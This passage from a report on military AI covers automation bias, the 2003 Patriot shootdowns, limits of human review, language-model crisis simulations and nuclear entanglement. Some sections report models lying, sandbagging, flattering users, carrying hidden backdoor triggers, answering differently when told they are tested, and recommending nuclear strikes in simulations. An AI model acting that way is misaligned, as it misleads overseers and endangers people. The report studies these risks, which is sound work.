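Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicts a rate of 20 per cent for people with the least background, a peak of 25 per cent at an intermediate level, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little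 about a subject are overconfident about it. On this interpretation, people with no background distrust AI, those with some background trust it too much, and experts know when to doubt it.

The fall at the expert end is less certain than it looks, because the study has much more data on people with little or moderate background than on experts. The model's published coefficients give a rate of 16 per cent only at an index score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86, where the predicted rate is about 19 per cent. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31.

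The 23 per cent includes people who corrected a mistake after good advice, so changing an answer is also not the same as automation bias. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who do barely better than chance have good reason to listen to an adviser. A more useful measure is whether people changed their answers in the right direction. Among those who had done badly in practice, this accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

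The participants were ordinary members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice by noting that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to expect such people to do the task differently from the public. But a trained crew would know the equipment and have discussed its faults. Experience with the Patriot missile system in 2003 suggests that training helps only if it teaches people when to doubt the machine.

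### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, counts these as two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

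Patriot's automatic mode used rules, not machine learning. Its engineers had adapted the rules from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects. Patriot had to work in lower, more crowded airspace, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse. Hawley calls the rules "brittle" because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

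Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile designed to home in on radars, and the crew let it fire in self-defence. Commanders then tried to ensure they could check a target before firing by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. Before the F-18 shootdown, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But because the system was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready allowed it to fire at the false track. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

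The military's expectations help to explain why the crews trusted the system. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the US military sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have left little time for human checks. A "missile" label would usually have been right if most incoming objects had been missiles, but it deserved more doubt when there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky.

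An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order before the F-18 shootdown. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had encouraged. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced crews' training and experience. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about relying on automatic mode. A general later asked him how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

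Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based air defence system. The Navy's approach was biased towards human judgement, and that bias also caused harm in one case, so telling operators to distrust the machine is not a general solution.

### When AI gives leaders more time, and when it takes time away

Faster software can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile will arrive 12 minutes after launch, staff need four minutes to interpret the sensor data, and an order takes three minutes to reach the forces. Leaders then have five minutes to decide. If AI cuts the interpretation to one minute, they have eight minutes.

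Now suppose leaders fear that the rival's AI could find and cut their communications six minutes after launch. Their order has to arrive before then, so even with the faster software they have only two minutes to decide. Without it they would have no time, since interpreting the data and sending the order take seven minutes. The belief that a rival might be this fast can therefore make automation seem necessary, even if the rival doesn't have the capability.

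The lost minutes matter most if better evidence would arrive during them. Suppose a ground radar can confirm or rule out an attack seven minutes after launch. Leaders can wait for the radar under the original deadline, which gives them until the ninth minute to decide. With the feared deadline, they have to decide by the third minute, based on a single alarm that may be only 9 per cent likely to be right.

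In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that faster detection could give leaders more time for what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. He also argues that fear of losing a conventional war at machine speed could push them towards rapid System 1 judgements. They might also plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning, before any incoming weapon has landed, or give local commanders advance authority to fire.

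Horowitz also presents the case that such dangers are exaggerated, and says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. Militaries test their equipment and want it to work, and leaders usually avoid giving up control over escalation. Nuclear-armed states already plan for things going badly wrong in a conventional war. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would automate a nuclear launch just to save a few minutes, especially if it is confident of its second-strike capability. They are less reassuring about smaller steps, such as employing fewer watch officers because the software has been reliable for years.

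Estimates of a rival's speed can also be wrong, as Soviet fears about the Pershing II missile were. The speed of a command network is much harder to establish than a missile's range, so similar mistakes about AI seem likely.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to go through three stages. In the first, hype leads people to overestimate the technology, and automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointments then create a trust gap, in which people rely on the technology too little even as it improves. With more knowledge and experience, they reach calibration, where their expectations match what it can do.

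Trusting AI too little can also be dangerous. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks trusting the software slightly too little could be useful in missile warning, because it would protect against automation bias.

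Patriot went through the first two stages very quickly. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the batteries launched no more missiles in that war. CNAS (2026) calls this loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns. That seems too strong, since Hawley notes that there were, luckily, no more enemy missiles to stop. But against an enemy with more missiles, the same decision could have led to many deaths.

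The third stage is not guaranteed. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they find out the next day whether it was right. The warning system in the first example gives a false alarm once in 27 years, so most officers would retire without experiencing one. Simulated alarms can help, but only if the designers think of the right failures. Users of language models get plenty of practice, but developers keep replacing the model, so an officer who has spent six months learning one model's weaknesses may have to start again after an update.

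Officers who have learned how their software performs in exercises don't know how it will perform against an enemy trying to deceive it. The rival also can't tell how much those officers trust the software, for example whether a naval base commander treats an alarm as a fact or as a reason to check another radar.

### New failures in language-model advice

Patriot had a narrow task, but Probasco, Burtell and colleagues worry about language-model products advertised as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that can identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, write plans and send commands to a drone. The developer may have tested only some of these tasks, and users can't easily tell which ones from talking to the assistant. Systems also fail when conditions change. For instance, a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might do poorly in Germany or Russia. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed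 Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises the same concern about AI used for targeting and battlefield decisions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* after the military began using such systems against Iran. It lists ways the most advanced models could fail. An enemy could corrupt the training data, feed the system false sensor readings, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but differently when it encounters a certain trigger. Developers could also reward the wrong thing without noticing. For example, a model rewarded for confirmed targets might learn to favour easy, unimportant ones. Researchers have seen these failures in experiments, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that they could plausibly affect military systems. The memo does not show how often the failures happen in military use.

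Sycophancy, one of the failures on the list, could make fear of a rival worse. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear or already believe. Suppose an officer worried about a surprise attack asks an assistant whether the evidence supports her fear. If the assistant would agree 95 per cent of the time when an attack was coming and 90 per cent when none was, its agreement should raise her estimate of the chance of attack from 9 per cent to only about 9.5 per cent. But she could easily find a page of fluent reasoning as convincing as confirmation from a second radar.

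Asking the model to explain itself may not solve this. CNAS reports that AI models have lied to users and deliberately done badly in tests, and calls this a new kind of insider threat for militaries. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy systems that produce faithful, readable records of their reasoning. These records would help investigators after a mistake, but a commander with two minutes to decide may not have time to read them.

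### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Both Patriot shootdowns happened with humans in the loop, the safeguard armed forces often promise in response to worries about AI. US policy already required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the term and that in practice it could mean little more than having someone sit at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

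A human reviewer is useful if she has evidence the software lacks, enough time to consider it, and the freedom to say no. Petrov overruled the machine because he trusted his own judgement. A targeting officer whose only information is the software's picture, label and recommendation has much less basis for overruling it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that officers who let the software do the analysis every day may gradually lose the ability to do it themselves.

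Careful review also takes time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. If a review takes ten minutes, 20 people can complete 120 an hour, far below the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions. Reaching that goal would take about 167 reviewers, which would undo much of the saving in staff that the Army hoped to get from AI. The delay probably doesn't matter when the target is a fixed base that analysts have watched for years, but there is no time for a ten-minute review when the target is an incoming missile.

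It might be better to save people's attention for the hardest cases. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's prediction.

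This policy would be risky in war, because an enemy will try to create cases in which the software is confident and wrong, and a single mistake could do far more harm than a bad fact-check. But the finding about effort is also a problem for human review. If officers relax when the software is confident, they will probably miss the errors that an enemy has caused in this way.

Other safeguards have to come earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, and that by the time a military fields a system, its design has largely determined how well people can oversee it. Patriot supports this argument, because its automatic mode gave crews few chances to intervene. Hoffman and Kim recommend limiting AI to narrow questions that it handles well and leaving the interpretation of a rival's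 intentions to people. They also want senior leaders to take part in testing so that they can recognise failures.

After 2003, the Army added more oversight of Patriot's decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's labels. These changes made the human in the loop more useful, although Hawley thought the training was still too short. A requirement for human approval is therefore worth keeping, especially where waiting does little harm. But it protects much less if commanders believe they will lose to a rival's software unless they approve every recommendation at once.

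## How language models behave in simulated crises

If a commander immediately approves every recommendation, her decisions depend on what her software tends to recommend. To study these tendencies, researchers have put language models in charge of governments in simulated crises and recorded their choices. The models almost never use nuclear weapons in some tests and almost always do in others. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers designed the crisis.

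### How researchers build a simulated crisis

The best-known early simulation is by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe it in detail in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* because they reused its design. One language model played eight invented countries, each with its own history and aims. Every day, each country received a summary of the state of the world and picked from 27 actions, which ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. A language model then worked out the consequences and wrote the next day's summary. Each game lasted 14 days and began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times.

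The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base had not been trained with human feedback, a process in which developers retrain a model towards the answers that people rate highly. All five models escalated early in the game, in ways the researchers could not predict, and GPT-4-Base escalated most. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). All five models are now obsolete, but later studies have kept much of the study's design.

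Each part of a simulation's design can change the result, including the role the model is given. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a response in 76 crisis scenarios, changing only which nuclear-armed state the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear policies. An earlier benchmark by Jensen, on foreign policy more broadly, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

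The options a study offers also affect what models choose. Jensen and colleagues let models choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. A model that picked at random would choose a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time. The actual rates ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. No option allowed a model to consult allies or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small check, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

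Researchers who add actions up into a score have to decide how bad each action is. On Rivera's scale, a peace negotiation scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60. A country that negotiates once a day for all 14 days of the simulation and launches one nuclear attack therefore still scores 32. Such a heavy penalty is probably right, but it means that a few rare events can decide which model looks most dangerous.

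Rare events are easy to miss in a small number of games. If a model launches nuclear weapons in 5 per cent of games, a set of ten games will include no launch about 60 per cent of the time. Even common choices vary between runs. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

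A simulation can show whether a model is more aggressive than people only if people play it too. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made this comparison using a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues summarise the finding cautiously, saying that models can be more aggressive than national security experts and that the models' answers shift when the scenario changes.

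### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had larger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in total.

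Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Models saw a description of each action but not the number Payne had given it, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

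In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on Payne's scale, which he calls tactical nuclear use. The percentage may be slightly too high, because the scale places threats to destroy cities, at 850 and 950, above actual strikes on military targets. A side that only made threats could therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon.

Strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 chose less extreme moves but reached it twice because the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level move by one to three steps to imitate an accident. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the opponent had to guess whether the escalation was deliberate.

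No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. But the rules favoured escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided the winner. A government in a real crisis might accept losing an island to avoid a nuclear war, but a player who did so in this game would have lost.

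### What deadlines did

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, though half of those ended in a knockout well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one, although it escalated about as far in both groups.

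The deadline may not have caused all of this, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one deadline scenario, models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they read that defeat meant the destruction of their political system and that "all options must be considered". The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

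GPT-5.2 threatened or used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have concluded that it was restrained, perhaps too restrained to deter anybody.

### How the models judged an opponent

The models' predictions were often close, but the largest errors could be disastrous. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On Payne's scale, limited economic sanctions and all-out conventional war are 80 points apart, although an error of that size matters less among the nuclear options, which are further apart. GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to underestimate escalation, and in 11 per cent of them the opponent's action was at least 200 points higher than predicted.

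Every turn, Payne showed each model its opponent's recent announcements and actions, which it could compare to judge credibility. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Of its moves between 200 and 500 points, 70 per cent went further than announced. Opponents did not adjust to this pattern despite seeing this record, and rated Claude about as credible as GPT-5.2.

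GPT-5.2's reputation misled its opponents in a different way. In one game, it had acted with restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional offensive on the final turn, because GPT-5.2 had often threatened stronger action than it took. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into strategic nuclear war. Gemini's forecast was reasonable given this past behaviour, but the approaching end of the game had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose.

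A model used to read a rival's intentions can describe the rival's record accurately and still fail to detect when that record no longer predicts the rival's behavior. The study's 21 games are too few to establish how often this happens.

### The same model in different tests

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a simple scenario. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Five of the nine models launched in most runs of every version of the test, including when Alpha was already winning easily.

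GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a varied set of crises | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns, against a nuclear-armed rival | 450 or higher in 100% of games |
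| Touchent | Last round, with a rival that cannot retaliate | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

Some of the difference arises because each of Payne's games contained many choices, about 31 counting both sides. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47 per cent of games. That is only half of Payne's figure for all models, so the stories and rules must account for much of the rest.

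Small changes in wording can affect a model's decisions as much as the situation does. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and specified the language the model should reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised the launch rate to 93 per cent, even though the prompt was already in English. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs. American and Japanese officers using the same model in a joint crisis could therefore get different advice without knowing why.

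### Making a model less aggressive

Wording can make a model less aggressive as well as more aggressive. Elbaum and Panter ran Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried changes that an officer could make without technical skill. They ran each version ten times from the neutral starting point.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
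| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to write about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to write about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation had much less effect, reducing the score by 8 per cent. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell to zero from an average of 0.08 per country in each game. That average amounts to about six actions across all ten games, so this finding rests on very few events. Even with the prompt, countries escalated over the 14 days, but less steeply.

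Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely continuation of its text. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and gives "negotiate" a probability of 90 per cent and "attack" 10 per cent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, which cuts "attack" to about 1 per cent. But if "attack" starts at 60 per cent, the same change raises it to 69 per cent. A low temperature therefore makes a model more predictable, but it makes the model calmer only if its most likely answer was already calm. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on Jensen's escalation questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

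The de-escalation prompt is more promising. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, found that framing the problem in terms of norms also strongly reduced escalation. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model in one scenario, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a lower escalation score could reflect wiser advice or just more timid advice. In practice, an officer can also delete a de-escalation prompt that another officer added.

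An escalation score also gives little information about who gets hurt. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 run 90 simulated air conflicts between six countries, and counted strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, or about 1.4 and 0.4 per cent of the maximum of 252 actions allowed in each simulation.

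Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the expected civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station. The average per strike rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. The menu probably made such strikes more likely because it listed a hospital as a target. A real targeting error is more likely to involve a hospital that the software has mislabelled. All three models are now old, so the comparison between them matters less than the method.

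### Whether models behave differently when tested

The most recent models have had little testing in simulated crises. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader, was given forecasts about a possible war, and rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The chance of success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost were each forecast as high or low, giving 32 combinations.

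The 20 models' average score for willingness to go to war was 20.7. When Chupilkin added a sentence telling each model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3. Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the chance of success and public support counted for less. There was no clear overall increase in the weight given to civilian victims.

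A safety test could therefore make a model look more peaceful than it would be in a headquarters. It could also make a model look more aggressive. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. A model that treats a crisis as a game may launch more readily than it would if the documents it was given looked real. Chupilkin's study shows that a single sentence changed the answers, but it does not show that any model was deceiving its testers.

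### What carries over to a real staff

A result such as "nuclear use in 95 per cent of games" can't predict how a country with AI in its headquarters would behave, because the games make the model head of state, which nobody is proposing to do in reality. A staff officer is more likely to ask a model for three courses of action, reject one and rewrite the others.

A model's tendencies could still affect the choice, since tired staff may start from its draft and automation bias may keep them close to it. Inconsistency between runs is probably the easiest problem to overlook. Across runs, DeepSeek's model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42 per cent of Jensen's escalation questions. An officer who asks once sees one confident answer, with no sign that a second attempt might have produced a very different one. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, although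 answers that agree could still be wrong.

Officers may also pass their own fears on to the model. In some scenarios, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. A planner who assumes the worst about a rival's hidden capabilities might easily write something similar in a prompt, then treat the model's more forceful plan as independent support for that assumption.

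Role-play results apply more directly when software plays the enemy. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that Drinkall describes, is meant to draft plans and automatically wargame courses of action. If the model playing the rival never concedes anything, as in Payne's games, planners may learn to expect a rival who can't be bargained with. They could check the model by having people play the same rival, or by testing whether it ever accepts an offer that a sensible government would take.

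A foreign intelligence service would find these tendencies hard to discover. Even if it knew which model a rival's staff used, it would still need to know the prompt, the temperature, the language and the documents the model could read. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its owner has configured it, which only the owner can easily do.

No published simulation appears to have varied what a model knew about its opponent's AI. Payne's briefings covered the rival's leader, its forces and the quality of the intelligence, but not its AI. The CSIS experiment could be adapted to test this with four groups, each told that the rival's AI is behind, level, ahead or unknown. It would cost little to run thousands of times with models. The results would show how uncertainty about a rival's AI changes the drafts that models give a commander, but not what the commander would do with them.

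## Attacks on command networks and the risk to nuclear forces

A commander's software relies on sensors, communication links and computers that an enemy can attack. Some of this equipment also warns leaders of a nuclear attack or carries orders to nuclear forces. An attack on it meant to win a conventional battle could therefore convince a nuclear-armed rival that a nuclear war is about to start.

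### What an attack on a network does

Disabling the network that finds targets for 50 missile batteries could make all of them less useful, whereas destroying a battery removes only one. AI makes such networks more tempting to attack. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council report, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI has much the same weaknesses as other computer systems, but that interference has greater consequences once commanders depend on it. The experts she consulted thought an enemy would most likely blind sensors, confuse the software with false information, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They rated people as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power.

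Each kind of attack affects the commander's view of the battle differently. Jamming interrupts reports and orders, but she will probably notice, and the links return once it stops. A cyber intrusion can slow her systems or shut them down. Corrupted data can be worse than missing data, because her map still looks complete when it might show the enemy advancing after they have halted. A strike on a data centre is obvious and could deprive many headquarters of their software at once. But the attacker may not know everything that ran there, which might include the analysis of warnings of nuclear attack.

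Kunertova also warns that in complex AI systems, foreign interference is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. If a network crashes during a crisis, leaders might retaliate for an attack that never happened, or spend hours looking for a fault while an enemy prepares its next strike.

These attacks can also make a war harder to stop. Suppose a government agrees to a ceasefire and orders 50 ships and missile batteries to hold their fire. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of receiving the order in time, the chance that all of them do is 95 per cent. If jamming cuts each unit's chance to 95 per cent, the chance that all 50 receive the order falls to about 8 per cent. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, whereas a real jammer would probably cut off all the units in an area. A rival that comes under fire after the ceasefire can't tell whether a unit missed the order or the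 government broke the agreement.

Commanders can tell units in advance whether to keep fighting or stop if they lose contact, but neither rule works well. If units keep fighting, the war continues wherever the links are down. If they stop, the enemy can halt them by jamming their communications. Deception can also make a war harder to end. Some players in the CSIS game wanted to deceive Purple's AI tools to give both sides time to think, but this could also have kept Purple's leaders from noticing an offer to stop.

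Attacking command software achieves less if the victim can manage without it. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that the nuclear risk from AI depends partly on whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure. An army that regularly practises with radios and paper maps might lose an hour if its network goes down, while one that never practises might be unable to fight. An outsider can rarely tell which kind of army it faces, so it can't predict whether an attack will cause a delay or a panic.

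### Equipment that serves conventional and nuclear missions

Strategists call the ways conventional and nuclear forces overlap "entanglement." A Carnegie Endowment study by teams from Russia and China applies the term to missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, forces that share bases or support, and conventional threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

Entanglement between nuclear and conventional systems is common. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2025) gives examples. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander system launches short-range missiles with either conventional or nuclear warheads. China's headquarters may have a similar overlap. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance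 at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that joint theatre command posts are thought to collect and analyse data from China's early-warning radars and satellites. An enemy would have strong reasons to attack those posts in a purely conventional war.

James Acton, the Carnegie nuclear policy expert, has done much of the work on what could follow. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, points out that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten shared command equipment in space or far from the likely fighting. He considers American strikes on Russia or China as well as Russian or Chinese strikes on the United States. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, he describes three ways such strikes could create pressure to use nuclear weapons:

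- Under crisis instability, a state faces use-or-lose pressure.
- In a case of misinterpreted warning, a state takes a conventional attack on shared equipment for preparation for a nuclear one.
- A damage-limitation window arises when a state can still reduce the harm from a nuclear war, for example with missile defences that need warning satellites, but expects to lose that ability soon. It then has a reason to act before the window closes.

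A secure second-strike capability protects well against crisis instability but less well against the other two risks. A country whose submarines are perfectly safe could still misread an attack on its radars, or want to protect its cities while its defences work.

Missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads create a similar problem. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting Chinese DF-26 missiles that they believe are conventional. If some had nuclear warheads, the Americans would accidentally destroy part of China's nuclear force, which Beijing would find extremely escalatory. Image-recognition software could speed up the hunt without making this mistake less likely, because a photograph of a launcher doesn't show which type of warhead its missile carries.

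### How a strike on a radar could look like the start of a nuclear attack

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are fighting a conventional war at sea. B has a large coastal radar that helps its missiles find ships and aircraft, and also detects ballistic missiles. A destroys the radar with a conventional missile to protect its fleet.

A screen goes blank in B's warning centre. Officers first have to find out whether a fault, jamming or an attack caused it. Ten minutes later, a caller from the coast confirms an explosion. The officers now have to work out why A chose this radar, and they know that A would want it destroyed before a nuclear attack.

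Before the strike, B's leaders thought there was a 1 per cent chance that A was preparing a nuclear attack. They put the probability that A would hit the radar at 90 per cent if it were preparing such an attack, but at only 10 per cent in a purely conventional war, because A has many other targets. The strike should therefore raise their estimate of a coming nuclear attack from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Their beliefs about A's AI can raise or lower this figure, as the table shows with invented numbers.

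| What B believes about A's AI | Chance of nuclear preparations before the strike | Chance A hits the radar in a conventional war | Chance of nuclear preparations after the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 1% | 10% | 8% |
| It chooses targets by military value | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| It can track B's mobile missiles | 5% | 10% | 32% |
| It can do both | 5% | 50% | 9% |

Targeting software might rank the radar near the top because so many of B's missiles depend on it, even if nobody on A's staff had thought about its nuclear role. The strike would then be weak evidence of A's intentions. But if A can track B's mobile missiles, a nuclear first strike would be more tempting for A, and the loss of the radar would be much more worrying. B's leaders can't check how A chose the target or whether A can track their missiles. They could reasonably arrive at any estimate from 2 to 32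 per cent after the same strike, and a worst-case planner would act on the highest.

AI in B's own headquarters may also make the next few hours harder. If B's warning software normally combines radar and satellite data, it must now rely on satellite data alone, perhaps under conditions its developers never tested. B would have a good reason to wait if the satellites detected no missile launches, but not if A had also jammed them.

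B's leaders may then send their mobile missiles out of garrison for protection. A's analysts see the launchers moving and have to decide whether B is hiding its missiles or getting ready to fire them. Both governments now have reason to fear a nuclear attack, even though A was trying to save some ships.

### What recent wars suggest

According to Su and colleagues, Ukraine used AI-guided drones on a large scale in 2024 and 2025 and damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a conventional attack on nuclear warning equipment doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, which made it much easier for Moscow to rule out an imminent nuclear attack. An American strike on the same radars would have been far more alarming. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024.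 The doctrine now covers attacks by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear-armed supporter and, as SIPRI notes, mentions drones.

India and Pakistan came closer to Acton's problem in May 2025. India hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, with BrahMos cruise missiles that reportedly used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear. He had reasons to stress the danger, but the short distances between the two countries and the missile's supersonic speed do leave little time to decide.

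Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response. AI might well identify the missile and its target sooner, but it could not determine from a flight path whether the warhead was nuclear, which was what Pakistan's leaders needed to know. The danger at Nur Khan came mainly from the choice of target and the short warning time, which would both have existed without AI guidance.

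The experts at Kunertova's workshop reached a similar view. They discussed an attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and concluded that the use of AI would not by itself make a nuclear response more likely. They thought the target, the damage and the number of casualties mattered more, but that AI's speed and opacity could make inadvertent escalation more likely. That fits the radar example, where AI matters mostly because it changes how B's leaders explain the damage.

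### The fear that AI will expose hidden nuclear forces

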